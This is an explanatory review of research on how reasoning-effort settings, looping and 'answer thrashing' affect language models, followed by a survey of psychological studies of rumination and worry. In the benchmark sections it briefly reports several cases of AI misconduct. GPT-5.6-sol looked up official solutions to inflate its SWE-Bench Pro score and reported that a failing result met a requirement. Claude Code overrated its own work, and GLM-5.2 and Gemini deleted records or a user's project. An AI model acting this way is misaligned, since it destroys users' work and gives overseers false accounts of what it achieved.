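Gema and colleagues' models date from 2025. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, changing the effort setting while keeping the tasks and prompts the same. They used AIME and GPQA questions and two sets of tasks for agents. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks that an agent carries out through the command line, and the 44 tasks they used from SWE-Bench Pro involve changes to real software projects.

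These are some of the results, from "low" to the highest setting tested:

| Model | AIME 2026 | GPQA | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 76% → 97% | 82% → 90% | 49% → 71% | 48% → 57% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 90% → 97% | 86% → 90% | 65% → 74% | 50% → 61% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97% → 100% | 91% → 93% | 76% → 82% | 59% → 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% → 97% | 79% → 90% | 57% → 75% | 57% → 50% |
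| Kimi K3 | 66% → 91% | 84% → 94% | 78% → 73% | 55% → 70% |
| Inkling | 78% → 94% | 65% → 88% | 31% → 37% | 25% → 55% |

Higher effort raised accuracy in 21 of these 24 comparisons. The two declines were small. Claude Sonnet 5 solved three fewer software tasks out of 44, and Kimi K3 solved four fewer command-line tasks out of 89. In a few cases, the second-highest setting did best. For example, GPT-5.6-sol solved 85% of the Terminal-Bench tasks at "high" and 82% at "xhigh", the setting above it.

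The software column uses Sun and colleagues' corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro. In the original, each project's history could contain the official solution. GPT-5.6-sol looked up that solution in 16% of tasks at "low" effort and 75% at "xhigh", and its score rose from 61% to 77%. After they removed the history and restricted internet access, the model scored 59% at both settings. Much of its original gain from higher effort therefore seems to have come from looking up solutions.

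### Tasks lost at higher effort

A model's average score can rise even though it fails some tasks it solved at a lower effort setting. When Inkling went from low to medium effort on GPQA, it solved 21 more questions but lost five, failing all four attempts at each. On Terminal-Bench, every model lost at least one task between its lowest and highest settings. GPT-5.6-sol gained five tasks and lost eight when it went from high to xhigh.

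Chance alone can also produce such losses. If a model has an 80% chance of solving a task at either setting, it will solve the task at the lower setting and fail at the higher one 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2). Over 89 such tasks, it would lose about 14 and gain about 14 without any change in ability. Chance could easily produce a split of five gains and eight losses.

Sun and colleagues make the same point. They ran each agent task only once per setting and describe the losses as observed reversals, not as proof that higher effort made a task harder to solve. They also analysed published results from DeepSWE, another set of software tasks, with four attempts per task at each setting. Agents solved some tasks at least once at the lower setting but failed all four attempts at the higher one, about as often as expected by chance. These experiments show that a higher setting doesn't guarantee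 success on every task solved at a lower one, but they don't identify tasks on which more effort is harmful.

### Higher costs and more checking

The evidence for wasted computation is stronger. Sun and colleagues compared costs on tasks that a model solved at every setting, so more effort could not have solved any more of them. In the most extreme case, the highest setting cost 42 times as much as the lowest. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost per task rose from $0.27 at low to $1.24 at xhigh. Part of the increase came from longer reasoning, but the agent also took about twice as many steps, and at each step the model had to process the growing record of its work.

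Turning reasoning off doesn't always save money. GPT-5.6-luna needed about 21 model calls per task with reasoning off and five at low effort, on tasks it solved at both settings. It cost more than four times as much with reasoning off.

Agents also checked their work more at higher effort. Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps in a sample of agents' records. On the corrected software tasks, all eight models checked more at the higher setting, both on tasks they solved at both settings and on tasks they failed at both. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved at both settings, its average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. These results show that much of the checking was unnecessary or ineffective, but they don't show that checking never changes an outcome, because the researchers compared only tasks with the same outcome at both settings.

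Two failures show that a model's checks can miss errors. In a task about inserting DNA, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest setting reported that its result met a numerical requirement. The result failed that requirement in the official test, while the low-effort attempt passed. In another task, GLM-5.2 had to remove sensitive information from a software project. At its highest setting, it checked more, but it also rewrote the project's history and deleted a record it was supposed to preserve.

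*An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) reports a similar weakness across 140 valid runs of coding agents. Higher effort most clearly affected the resources the agents used, while its effect on quality depended on the measure. In one group of runs, Claude Code overestimated the quality of its results 83% of the time, and there was no sign that higher effort reduced this overconfidence.

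### Where the gains stop

Other tests from 2026 also found substantial benefits from higher effort. In *GIM*, going from low to high effort raised the scores of six models by 0.6 to 0.9 points, on a scale where all the tested models spanned about three points. This gain is as large as the difference between two leading models. From low to medium effort, scores rose most on spatial, procedural and quantitative problems, and least on following constraints. However, going from high to xhigh added just 0.012 points for GPT 5.4 Pro, well within the margin of error.

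Patel and colleagues also found that technical failures can make high effort look worse than it is. At high settings, these failures left some attempts at hard problems with a truncated or empty response. GPT 5.4 scored lower at xhigh than at high when they counted these responses as wrong, but higher when they treated them as missing. An empty response is useless to the user, but it isn't a sign of worse reasoning.

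In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) had agents forecast real events from January to March 2026, using only the news available on each simulated day. GPT 5.5's accuracy improved with effort up to "high" and then levelled off. Its probability estimates also improved with effort. With reasoning off, they were so poor that it would have scored better by making no forecasts. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) reports an even larger gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which finished 55% of its five-task sequences at low effort and 100% at high. In a harder version, it went from 10% to 90%.

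*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) is often cited as evidence that more thinking hurts. It tested nine models as agents on nine sets of tasks, including programming, web browsing and customer service. The abstract says that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but the detailed results show only that it did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, including any ties. Even if all 21 were declines, accuracy improved in the other 15, so this is much weaker evidence of harm than the abstract suggests.

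Higher effort can be a clearer disadvantage when an agent has limited time or steps. In *CLASHarness*, only Gemini 3.5 Flash got worse, falling from 13.5% to 3% because repetitive reasoning used up its 20 steps per task. *LOLPlay* (2026) tested agents in the video game League of Legends, which keeps running while they reason. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 36 tasks at both low and medium effort but 6 at high, and two other models also did best at low. Delay is a likely reason, but the experiment didn't separate it from other effects of effort.

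Anthropic warns developers that the "max" effort setting can make Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 overthink some tasks that need structured output or less intelligence. It gives no such warning for the newer Claude Fable 5.2. It advises developers to test several settings on their own tasks rather than carry one over from an older model.

Tests of effort settings need tasks that leave room for improvement. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes two software tasks on which Claude Opus 5 earned full marks at all five settings, so more effort could not have raised its score. On one of the tasks, the highest setting cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest.

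### Features of the tasks that suffer

The most direct evidence concerns irrelevant material, which Gema and colleagues added to questions that models could otherwise answer almost perfectly. But they found no decline on ordinary arithmetic tests such as GSM8K, or on GSM-IC, which adds irrelevant information to school mathematics problems. Ghosal and colleagues did lower accuracy on GSM8K, but by forcing small models to reason far beyond their usual length. Distractors were more harmful in the counting task, perhaps because any calculation there is a mistake, whereas GSM-IC problems still require one.

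A misleading framing can matter more than the amount of irrelevant text. The imitation paradoxes show this best, because adding more irrelevant text made them easier. A model that recognises a familiar problem may use a long trace to carefully apply the wrong method.

More thinking is riskier on easy questions because, as with revision, a model that starts with mostly right answers has more of them to change to wrong ones. Easy questions alone don't cause accuracy to fall, as the results on ordinary arithmetic show, but they make any harmful influence more visible and extra computation more likely to be wasted.

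The last feature is the lack of a way to check an answer. Grade predictions got worse when a model had only its own ideas about what influences grades, but not when it could compare the student with real examples. Stav and colleagues also found that revision helped more on tasks whose answers are easier to check. Their largest gains included logic puzzles from BBEH, which Gema and colleagues also used. Longer natural traces on those puzzles were less accurate, but revising a finished answer improved it. For this kind of task, how the model uses extra reasoning seems to matter more than the amount.

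## Reasoning that gets stuck: repetition and wavering

Extra reasoning can improve an answer only if it adds something, such as a new approach or a check that could fail. In some traces, the model stops adding anything long before the end. It repeats the same sentence, rewords the same options, or switches back and forth between two answers. A model that keeps repeating one sentence may never answer, because the software cuts it off at its token limit.

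### Cycles in a reasoning trace

In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) divided DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces into stages. The model restates the problem, then reaches a first answer in what they call the bloom cycle. Reconstruction cycles usually follow, in which the model reconsiders something from the bloom cycle, often starting with "Wait" or "Alternatively". Finally, it settles on an answer. GPT-4o labelled these stages in 400 traces from four kinds of task, including mathematics and grammatically confusing sentences, and the researchers inspected the labels. Restating the problem and settling on an answer took about the same amount of text in every task. The traces differed mainly in how much reconstruction they contained.

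In one easy problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. DeepSeek-R1 got the right total, 3, in its bloom cycle. It then reconsidered three times what "half that much" might refer to and got 3 each time.

A harder problem is to count the ways eight people can sit around a table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas want to sit together. The model first treated the three as a block and got 720, the correct answer. It then fixed Pierre's seat, put the other two on either side of him and got 240, which is too low because it leaves out the arrangements with Pierre at an end of the group. It questioned which answer was correct, repeated the same calculation in cycle 13, and questioned it again. By cycle 20, it had also got 480.

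Long reconstruction cycles usually contained a new approach, as in the step from 720 to 240. They were most common early on but occasionally reappeared later. In short cycles, the model either dropped a new idea almost immediately or returned to one it had already examined. Marjanović and colleagues call the second pattern rumination, after cattle chewing the cud. Psychologists use the word more narrowly, for repetitive and passive thinking about one's own distress or problems.

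### Measuring repetition

To estimate how much a trace ruminates, Marjanović and colleagues calculated the share of its five-word sequences that are repeats. They also measured the variety of its vocabulary with the formula

H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w) / log₂ N

where N is the number of words in the trace and p(w) is the share of them that are the word w. H is 1 if every word is different and 0 if the trace consists of one word repeated. On mathematics problems, repetition rose with difficulty and variety fell. The rumination rate also differed between the four kinds of task, but the tasks with the most reconstruction did not necessarily have the highest rates.

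Counting repeated phrases misses rumination that uses new words. For example, "White needs one bolt" and "so a single bolt is enough for the white" make the same point without sharing a five-word sequence. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) sorted the sentences of looping traces into 200 groups according to the model's internal state as it wrote them. They found that traces tended to cycle through the same few groups in different words before they began to repeat themselves word for word.

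The rate also counts harmless repetition, since a model may need the same formula many times in one calculation. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) first counted a response as looping if any 10-word sequence appeared ten times, which was true of 49% of responses by a model called QwQ-32B. When they required a 30-word sequence to appear 20 times, the share fell to 4%. They read responses that met only the looser definition and found that nearly all had reused an expression for good reason.

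The length of a trace also affects H, and models write more on hard problems. Suppose a trace uses 1,024 different words equally often. H is 0.83 if the trace is 4,096 words long and 0.71 if it is 16,384 words long. Some of the reported effect of difficulty may therefore be an effect of length.

### How a loop starts

Pipis and colleagues examined a reasoning trace by OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model that had learned to reason from traces written by QwQ-32B. In the problem, twelve letters are paired at random and each pair is sorted into a two-letter word. The task is to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. The small model counted the possible pairings correctly, but then kept restating that each word is a sorted pair until it wrote nothing else. The researchers cut the trace just before this final loop and had each model continue it five times. The small model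 got stuck every time, while QwQ-32B never did and sometimes reached the right answer.

Their explanation is that the small model found it easy to learn to restate a fact but hard to learn which step comes next. Suppose that at some point in a problem, the larger model takes the right next step 70% of the time and goes back to something familiar 30% of the time. If the small model can't tell which of five possible steps is right, its best guess in training is to split the 70% equally, giving each step 14%. Going back, at 30%, is then its most probable action. If it always takes the most probable action, it will go back, arrive at the same point and go back again.

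If the larger model goes back with probability p and the small one can't distinguish between n steps, the small one gives each of those steps a probability of (1 − p)/n. With p = 0.3, three such steps are enough to cause a loop, because each gets only 0.7/3 ≈ 0.23, which is less than the 0.3 for going back.

The researchers tested this with a small transformer that had to navigate a diagram. A starting point led to a junction with five paths, one of which ended at the goal. The training examples were walks that moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. When the trained model always took its most probable step, it reached the goal only 5.5% of the time, although choosing a path at random would have succeeded 20% of the time. Many of its walks went back and forth between the start and the junction.

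A model can also get stuck by making the same mistake each time it starts again. In another trace, OpenThinker3-1.5B had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It left the last digit out of a sum, concluded that this digit would have to be 0 and recognised the contradiction. It then started again and made essentially the same mistake five more times.

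The diagram task reproduced this too. This time, each training walk took a random path and returned to the start only if the path was wrong. The trained model slightly favoured some paths over others, and it ranked the same path first on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. It reached the goal 44% of the time when it always took its top-ranked path, and about 99% of the time when its choices included some randomness.

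### Why a loop continues

Once a model has repeated itself a few times, it assigns a higher and higher probability to the same text coming next. Similarly, Sinha and colleagues found that wrong sums in a conversation make further wrong sums more likely. In the diagram task, Pipis and colleagues produced the repetition effect by making just one training example in 1,000 a walk that loops. The model's probability of returning to the start then rose towards 100% as a loop went on.

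Duan and colleagues connect this growing confidence with attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to weigh earlier tokens when it computes the next one. The models they studied gave most weight to the beginning of the text and to the latest tokens. Once the latest tokens are all repetition, they lead the model to predict more repetition, which it then adds to the text.

Just before a loop, traces also contained more sentences than usual starting with words like "But" and "Wait", and these words received unusually high weight. Duan and colleagues regard this as a trigger for the loop. But they compared traces with and without loops, so the words may be a sign that the model is no longer producing new ideas, rather than a cause of the loop. In Tsui's experiments, a single "Wait" helped models correct their errors.

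### Temperature, model size and training

The temperature setting controls how randomly the software picks each token. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token. At temperature 1, it picks at random according to the model's probabilities, so the small model in the example above would go back only 30% of the time.

All nine reasoning models that Pipis and colleagues tested on AIME problems looped at temperature 0, and looping became less common as the temperature rose. But the added randomness doesn't help a model learn which step is right. In one version of the diagram task, walks at temperature 1 were still 2.7 times as long as those of a model that had learned the task perfectly. Randomness also helps less once a loop is established. If the probability of another repetition has reached 99.9%, a model at temperature 1 will repeat itself about 1,000 times on average before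 it stops.

The two studies seem to disagree about model size. Pipis and colleagues found that larger models in the same family loop less. At temperature 0, versions of the Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output looped in 76% of responses with 1.5 billion parameters, 49% with 7 billion and 37% with 32 billion. Duan and colleagues found no significant link with size. They used LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks designed to provoke loops, and counted repeated statements and repeated digits separately:

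| Model | Statement loops | Number loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1, 7B | 45% | 17% | 62% |
| The same, 14B | 37% | 19% | 56% |
| The same, 32B | 36% | 14% | 50% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 10% | 19% | 29% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 5% | 22% | 27% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 4% | 26% | 31% |

Within both families, larger models had fewer statement loops. Number loops, which occur in tasks such as calculating a square root to hundreds of digits, did not decline with model size. The differences between families are large enough that comparing all the models at once could hide an effect of size.

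Those differences suggest that training matters at least as much as size. Statement loops were rare in models without reasoning training, probably because their training involved less restating and reconsidering. Training on a stronger model's reasoning traces can make looping worse. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its AIME responses at temperature 0, compared with 4% for its teacher, QwQ-32B. In the diagram task, loops at temperature 0 disappeared when the training walks favoured untried paths.

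Most models looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hardest AIME problems and 13% of the easiest. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were the exception. They often found the answer and then kept repeating that they were about to present it. This happened more on easy problems because the models solved more of them.

Commercial models looped less often. On LoopBench, Claude Opus 4.1 looped in 4.7% of tasks with reasoning on, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 5.3%. Neither looped on AIME 2025.

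### Working out one answer and writing another

A model can also derive the right answer repeatedly and still write a wrong one. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), a report on the model's testing. In one training example, the model had to find the area of a triangle. The last step was −½S = −12, so S = 24. The model worked this out repeatedly but kept writing 48. It wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident" and suggested that a demon had possessed it. At the end, it derived 24 once more and gave 48 as its final answer.

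The suspected cause is a wrong answer to this problem in the training data, which led the training system to give the model a higher reward for 48. The model seems to have memorised 48 while its reasoning still led to 24. In support of this, Anthropic's researchers traced the 48 to a feature, a pattern of internal activity associated with a particular concept, that promotes saying "48". The feature was already active in the problem statement, before any calculation.

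Answer thrashing therefore differs from DeepSeek-R1's hesitation over the seating problem. DeepSeek-R1 had arguments for both 720 and 240, so a better check could have shown which was right. Claude had an argument only for 24, and checking it again did not stop the memorised answer from returning.

Anthropic's later system card for Claude Mythos Preview revises the explanation because thrashing also occurred with variable names in code. The cause can be any memorised sequence, not just a wrongly marked answer. According to *Answer Thrashing*, an online summary of the card, the model in one example kept writing "81.0 mW" although it had identified the answer as 405 or 810.

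Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01% of transcripts, and that it was about 70% less frequent in training Mythos Preview than in training Opus 4.6. The model usually recovers, but occasionally it gives up and returns something like an empty list. Anthropic saw no such distressed behaviour when it tried Opus 4.6 in ordinary use, and does not expect thrashing to be common in real use of Mythos Preview.

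### Distress-like text after repeated failure

Google's Gemini has had outbursts similar to Claude's. In August 2025, news outlets reported that Gemini was calling itself a failure and that Google was working on a fix. In one reported case, it deleted a user's entire project after a series of self-critical remarks. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) tried to reproduce such behaviour in Gemini, in Google's open Gemma models and in models from five other families.

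The researchers gave the models tasks such as number puzzles with no solution and rejected every answer, often with just "No, that's not right. Try again." Another AI model rated the frustration expressed in each response from 0 to 10. After eight attempts at an impossible puzzle, more than 70% of the conversations with the largest Gemma model reached a score of 5 or higher. For models other than Gemma and Gemini, the figure was below 1%. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first attempt to 5.5 on the eighth, and some of its responses became incoherent. Gemini remained coherent but apologised for its "frankly astounding inability to solve this puzzle".

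The difference seems to come from the later stages of training, which turn a model that continues text into an assistant. Before these stages, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed similar amounts of frustration. Afterwards, Gemma expressed more and the other two expressed less.

Soligo and colleagues then trained Gemma on 280 pairs of responses to number puzzles to prefer the calm response in each pair over the frustrated one. The share of responses scoring 5 or higher fell from 35% to 0.3%, and performance on mathematics and science tests did not decline. But when the trained model continued a text that was already extremely frustrated, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or higher. As with verbatim loops, the text already written made it hard for the model to stop.

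Failure can have a similar effect even when no user criticizes the model. Anthropic describes a case in which a command-line tool that Mythos Preview needed returned no output. The model tried 847 times, with increasingly strange workarounds and comments such as "This is getting desperate".

Emotional language doesn't necessarily mean the reasoning has got worse. Soligo and colleagues' number puzzles had no solution, so they couldn't show whether frustration makes a model less likely to answer correctly. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports that rejection made a model express more frustration and break more rules, but that the model was no worse afterwards at correcting arithmetic errors.

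### What this says about experience

In these transcripts, models write as if they were distressed. Soligo and colleagues say their results can't determine whether this reflects coherent internal states, role-play or patterns learned from how people write when frustrated.

Anthropic's researchers also found that, in Opus 4.6, an internal feature associated with panic and anxiety was active during answer thrashing, and one associated with frustration was active in some cases. In 40 examples from Mythos Preview, internal patterns for "stubborn" and "outraged" rose on average when the model first wrote the wrong answer and returned to normal when it recovered. These findings are evidence that the emotional words correspond to something in the model's computation, but they don't show that the model feels anything, since a model also needs some representation of panic to write about a character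 who panics. The panic feature was also active in many long traces that expressed no distress.

In an interview with Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 said that thrashing would be "a candidate for genuinely bad experience" if it has experiences at all. Anthropic considers such interviews an imperfect source, and the model had read a draft of the system card before some of them. Anthropic also says it is uncertain whether the concept of wellbeing applies to Claude.

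Training a model to sound calm could make the question harder to study, because the model might stop expressing a state that still affects what it does. Soligo and colleagues found that their training also reduced the internal signs of negative emotion in Gemma, but they warn that this may not hold for more capable models. These signs can be useful even if nobody knows whether the model feels anything. Anthropic sometimes used them during the training of Mythos Preview to find badly posed tasks.

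## Unproductive rumination and constructive reflection in people

Psychologists studied repetitive thinking long before reasoning models existed. They wanted to know why some people feel better after thinking at length about a problem, while others feel worse and solve nothing. Some of their findings have led researchers to look for similar effects in language models.

### Brooding and reflection

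In 1987, the psychologist Susan Nolen-Hoeksema proposed response styles theory, according to which the way people respond to a low mood affects how long it lasts. People who ruminate focus passively and repetitively on their distress and its causes and consequences. They may hope that understanding the mood will end it, but the theory predicts that rumination makes depression more likely and prolongs it.

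Researchers usually measure rumination by asking people how often they think or do each of 22 things when they feel sad, from 1 (almost never) to 4 (almost always). In *Rumination Reconsidered*, Treynor, Gonzalez and Nolen-Hoeksema (2003) pointed out that some of these items nearly match items in depression questionnaires. For example, "Think about how sad you feel" is close to "I feel sad". This overlap would produce a correlation between rumination and depression even if neither affected the other.

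They therefore removed 12 items and analysed which of the other ten tended to go together. These formed two groups of five, brooding and reflection. Brooding consists of gloomy thoughts such as "What am I doing to deserve this?" and "Why can't I handle things better?" Reflection is a more deliberate attempt to understand the problem, for example by analysing recent events or writing down one's thoughts.

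The data came from 1,130 adults in the San Francisco Bay Area, who answered the questions twice, a year apart:

| Relationship with depression | Brooding | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation at the first interview | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Correlation with depression a year later | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Coefficient for depression a year later, allowing for initial depression and the other score | 0.16 | −0.06 |

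Brooding predicted more depression a year later, and reflection predicted slightly less. Treynor and colleagues suggest that reflection may go along with a low mood at first but eventually help people solve their problems.

The evidence for this benefit is weak. People who reflected more were, if anything, slightly more depressed a year later, and reflection was associated with less depression only after the statistical adjustment. People who were more depressed at the first interview also reflected more at the second, so reflection may partly be a result of depression. Brooding and reflection are also not cleanly separate habits, since people who brooded more tended to reflect more (a correlation of 0.37).

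Later research supports the distinction between brooding and reflection but also shows its limits. In a study of adolescents, brooding predicted later depressive symptoms and reflection did not. *Memory Specificity and Mindfulness Jointly Moderate the Effect of Reflective Pondering* found that, among people with a history of recurrent depression, the effect of reflection depended on how mindful they were and how specific their memories were, so reflection may be harmless for some people but not for others.

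### Experiments on rumination

Watkins (2008), in *Constructive and Unconstructive Repetitive Thought*, reviewed the research on rumination, worry, planning and other kinds of repetitive thinking. Many studies had followed people who were not depressed and found that those who ruminated more were more likely to become depressed. But many of these studies did not account for earlier episodes of depression, which could have led to both the rumination and the later depression.

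Researchers can rule this out experimentally by choosing which participants ruminate. In the standard experiment, some participants spend eight minutes concentrating on sentences such as "Think about the way you feel inside", while the others picture scenes unrelated to themselves, such as a fire in a fireplace. Among participants already in a low mood, those who ruminated felt worse afterwards than those who pictured the scenes. They also remembered more negative events, concentrated less well and were worse at solving social problems. Participants who were not in a low mood showed no such differences.

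These experiments usually lacked a group that received no instructions, so some of the difference may have come from the benefits of distraction. Adding such a group wouldn't fully solve the problem, because people in a low mood may ruminate when they have nothing else to do. However, experiments on worry did include a no-instruction group, and a short period of worry still lowered people's mood.

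In another experiment in Watkins's review, the effect of reflection depended on how depressed the students already were. They thought about a recent bad result in their studies and imagined how it could have gone better. Students with mild to moderate depression more often thought of specific things they could have done differently, while those with severe depression more often blamed their own character and were less able to see the event more positively afterwards.

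Thinking that makes no progress is also a warning sign. In a study of first-year law students, those who said they often got stuck when they thought about a difficult problem tended to have more symptoms of depression 13 weeks later, as did those who fantasised about the problem going away. This held even after the researchers allowed for the students' initial symptoms.

### "Why?" and "how?"

Watkins uses three factors to explain why repetitive thinking sometimes helps and sometimes harms: whether its content is positive or negative, the context, which includes the person's mood, self-esteem and circumstances, and whether the thinking is abstract or concrete. After a failed job interview, someone thinking abstractly might ask, "Why do I always fail?", while someone thinking concretely might ask, "How did I answer the question about my last job?" The concrete question is easier to answer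 and more likely to suggest what to do next time.

To test the effect of abstract thinking, Watkins made participants fail at a task and then had them write about it. One group answered abstract questions such as "Why did you feel this way?", and the other answered concrete ones such as "How did you feel moment-by-moment?" In the abstract group, but not the concrete one, people who tended to dwell on failures were in a worse mood 12 hours later than people who didn't.

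In a second experiment, participants instead practised one of the two ways of thinking before they knew they would fail at something. Again, a tendency to dwell on failures was linked to a worse reaction only in people who had practised abstract thinking.

Both experiments measured mood, which is weak evidence of how well people reason. Watkins and Moulds (2005), in *Distinct Modes of Ruminative Self-Focus*, tested problem solving and found that depressed patients did better after thinking about themselves in concrete terms than in abstract ones.

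Questionnaire results only partly support equating concrete thinking with reflection and abstract thinking with brooding. *Assessing Repetitive Negative Thinking Using Categorical and Transdiagnostic Approaches* reports an earlier study that measured all four. Abstract thinking correlated strongly with brooding (0.62), but concrete thinking did not correlate significantly with reflection (0.10). One reflection item even involves analysing why one is depressed, which is a "why" question.

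The three factors may also differ in importance. According to *Efficacy of cognitive behavioral therapy in treating repetitive negative thinking*, a review of treatment studies, how people think appears to predict psychological problems better than what they think about. This fits Watkins's emphasis on abstraction, although it doesn't show that abstraction is the most important part of the process.

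### When people stop

Research on worry has looked more closely at when people stop thinking. Worry is mostly about possible future threats, while rumination in Nolen-Hoeksema's sense is about present distress. Davey and Meeten (2016), in *The Perseverative Worry Bout*, reviewed experiments that measure persistence with an interview. The interviewer asks what worries the person about a problem, then what would be bad about that answer if it came true, and repeats this second question for each new answer. The interview ends when the person has no more answers, and researchers count the steps.

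People who worry a lot produce more steps than people who don't. In *Mood-as-input and catastrophic worrying* (2001), Startup and Davey found that a bad mood also made people produce more steps when they had to say what was good about a situation. This suggests that a bad mood bringing more bad outcomes to mind is not the whole explanation.

A better explanation comes from an idea that Martin and colleagues tested in 1993. People use their mood as information about whether to continue, and what it tells them depends on their stop rule:

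| Stop rule | In a bad mood | In a good mood |
|---|---|---|
| Give as many answers as you can | Continue for longer | Stop sooner |
| Stop when you no longer feel like continuing | Stop sooner | Continue for longer |

Someone who wants to think of every possible problem takes a bad mood as a sign that they haven't finished, while someone who continues only as long as they feel like it takes it as a reason to stop.

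Startup and Davey also gave each rule to people who worry a lot and people who don't. The worriers produced significantly more steps than the others under the "as many as you can" rule, and slightly fewer under the other rule. Their persistence therefore seems to depend on the rule they use rather than on a general habit of persisting, and worriers tend to favour "as many as you can".

Davey and Meeten describe another way a bad mood could prolong worry. A bad mood makes people think more carefully and set higher standards, so they may need longer to be satisfied. This probably contributes, but it doesn't explain why a bad mood makes people stop sooner under the other rule. That reversal is the best evidence that people use mood as a signal.

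A more direct test would be to convince people that their mood has nothing to do with the task. If they use mood as information, they should then ignore their mood. Meeten tried this with angry people and found no effect on how they did the task. But the attempt barely changed what they thought had caused their anger, so this is weak evidence against the theory.

The theory also has to explain why worry ever ends. If worrying lowers a person's mood, and a low mood leads them to continue, they should never stop. Davey, Eldridge and colleagues, in *An analysis of changes in mood and stop rule use*, found that worriers' moods got worse during the interview. In a second experiment, people had moved away from the "as many as you can" rule by the end. This change of rule might let them stop, but they may instead have run out of answers and then reported a rule that fitted.

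Uncertainty can also make it harder to stop worrying. Worriers tend to want more evidence before they make a decision, and experiments that made people less tolerant of uncertainty led them to produce more steps in the interview. Similarly, Ward and colleagues (2003), in *Can't Quite Commit*, found that people who tend to ruminate were less confident in their plans and less willing to commit to them.

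### When thinking makes people's answers worse

Most of this research measures how people feel. Knowing when thinking makes people's answers worse is more useful for comparing them with language models.

In *Thinking Too Much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) found that analysing one's reasons can harm judgement. Students who analysed why they liked or disliked several jams gave ratings that agreed less with those of experts. Wilson and Schooler suggest that people focus on reasons that are easy to put into words, even if those reasons have little to do with their original preference. Agreement with experts is a debatable standard for a matter of taste, but Claude Opus 4 showed a similar pattern on a task with a clearer standard, predicting students' grades. When it reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to plausible factors that predicted the grades less well.

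Second thoughts can also improve answers. Kruger, Wirtz and Miller (2005), in *Counterfactual Thinking and the First Instinct Fallacy*, found that when students changed an exam answer, they gained marks more often than they lost them. The students chose which answers to change, probably because they had some reason to doubt them, so the finding doesn't show that reconsidering every answer would help. In most experiments on revision, researchers ask the model to reconsider all of its answers, including ones it had no reason to doubt.

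Correction and corruption rates also can't be calculated from the exam results alone, because that requires knowing how many right and wrong answers the students left unchanged.

### Testing the same tasks on models

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested whether tasks on which thinking in words harms people would also be harder for models that reason step by step. They chose six tasks from psychology and adapted them for models from 2024. In most cases, they compared the same model answering directly and answering after written reasoning. These are some of the results:

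| Task | Effect of thinking in words on people | Effect of written reasoning on models |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise strings of letters that follow hidden rules | Worse in some studies | Mostly worse (GPT-4o: 87.5% → 64.4%) |
| Recognise a face among similar ones | Worse | Worse (GPT-4o: 64% → 51%) |
| Learn labels that have exceptions | Slower | Slower (GPT-4o: 2.9 → 12.5 rounds) |
| Notice that two statements contradict each other | Worse | Mixed (GPT-4o: 53% → 94%; Gemini 1.5 Pro: 73% → 68%) |
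| Judge water levels in tilted cups | Worse than imagining the movement | No significant change |
| Choose the best of four apartments | Worse | Mostly better (Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 81% → 95% on the easiest set) |

Written reasoning also hurt models' performance in the first three tasks. In the letter task, a model was given 15 strings that followed a set of hidden rules and had to decide whether a new string followed them too. People can often do this without being able to say what the rules are. Liu and colleagues tested eight models both with and without written reasoning. Seven did worse with it, some by only about 2 points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not change significantly.

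The largest difference was between two models. On a smaller set of these problems, GPT-4o got 94% right without written reasoning, while o1-preview, which always reasons before answering, got 58%. Guessing would give 50%. Other differences between the models may have contributed to this gap, so GPT-4o's own drop of 23 points is better evidence that written reasoning lowered accuracy.

The task with exceptions shows most clearly what can go wrong. The model had to learn which of two labels belonged to each of ten vehicles. One feature predicted the label for eight of them, but to get all ten right, the model had to remember which label went with each licence plate. After every guess, the model was told whether it was right, and this feedback stayed in the conversation.

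When GPT-4o answered directly, it got all ten vehicles right by the second or third round. With written reasoning, it still got only about eight right after 15 rounds, when the experiment ended. It had the correct labels but kept relying on the general rule. Telling it explicitly to match licence plates solved the problem. External feedback therefore doesn't always stop a model from repeating an error, because the model may not use it.

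### Why some effects did not carry over

Liu and colleagues attribute the other three results to differences between people and models. In the apartment task, people saw 48 statements for four seconds each and had to remember them. The models could go back to every statement and add up the advantages and disadvantages. In the contradiction task, they think the models benefited from having seen a lot of formal logic in training, while the people in the original study had no training in it.

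The cup task is different because people did better when they imagined tilting the cups. A model has no experience of moving a cup to draw on, so it had no such ability for written reasoning to interfere with. All the models also did poorly on this task with or without reasoning, so a harmful effect would be hard to detect.

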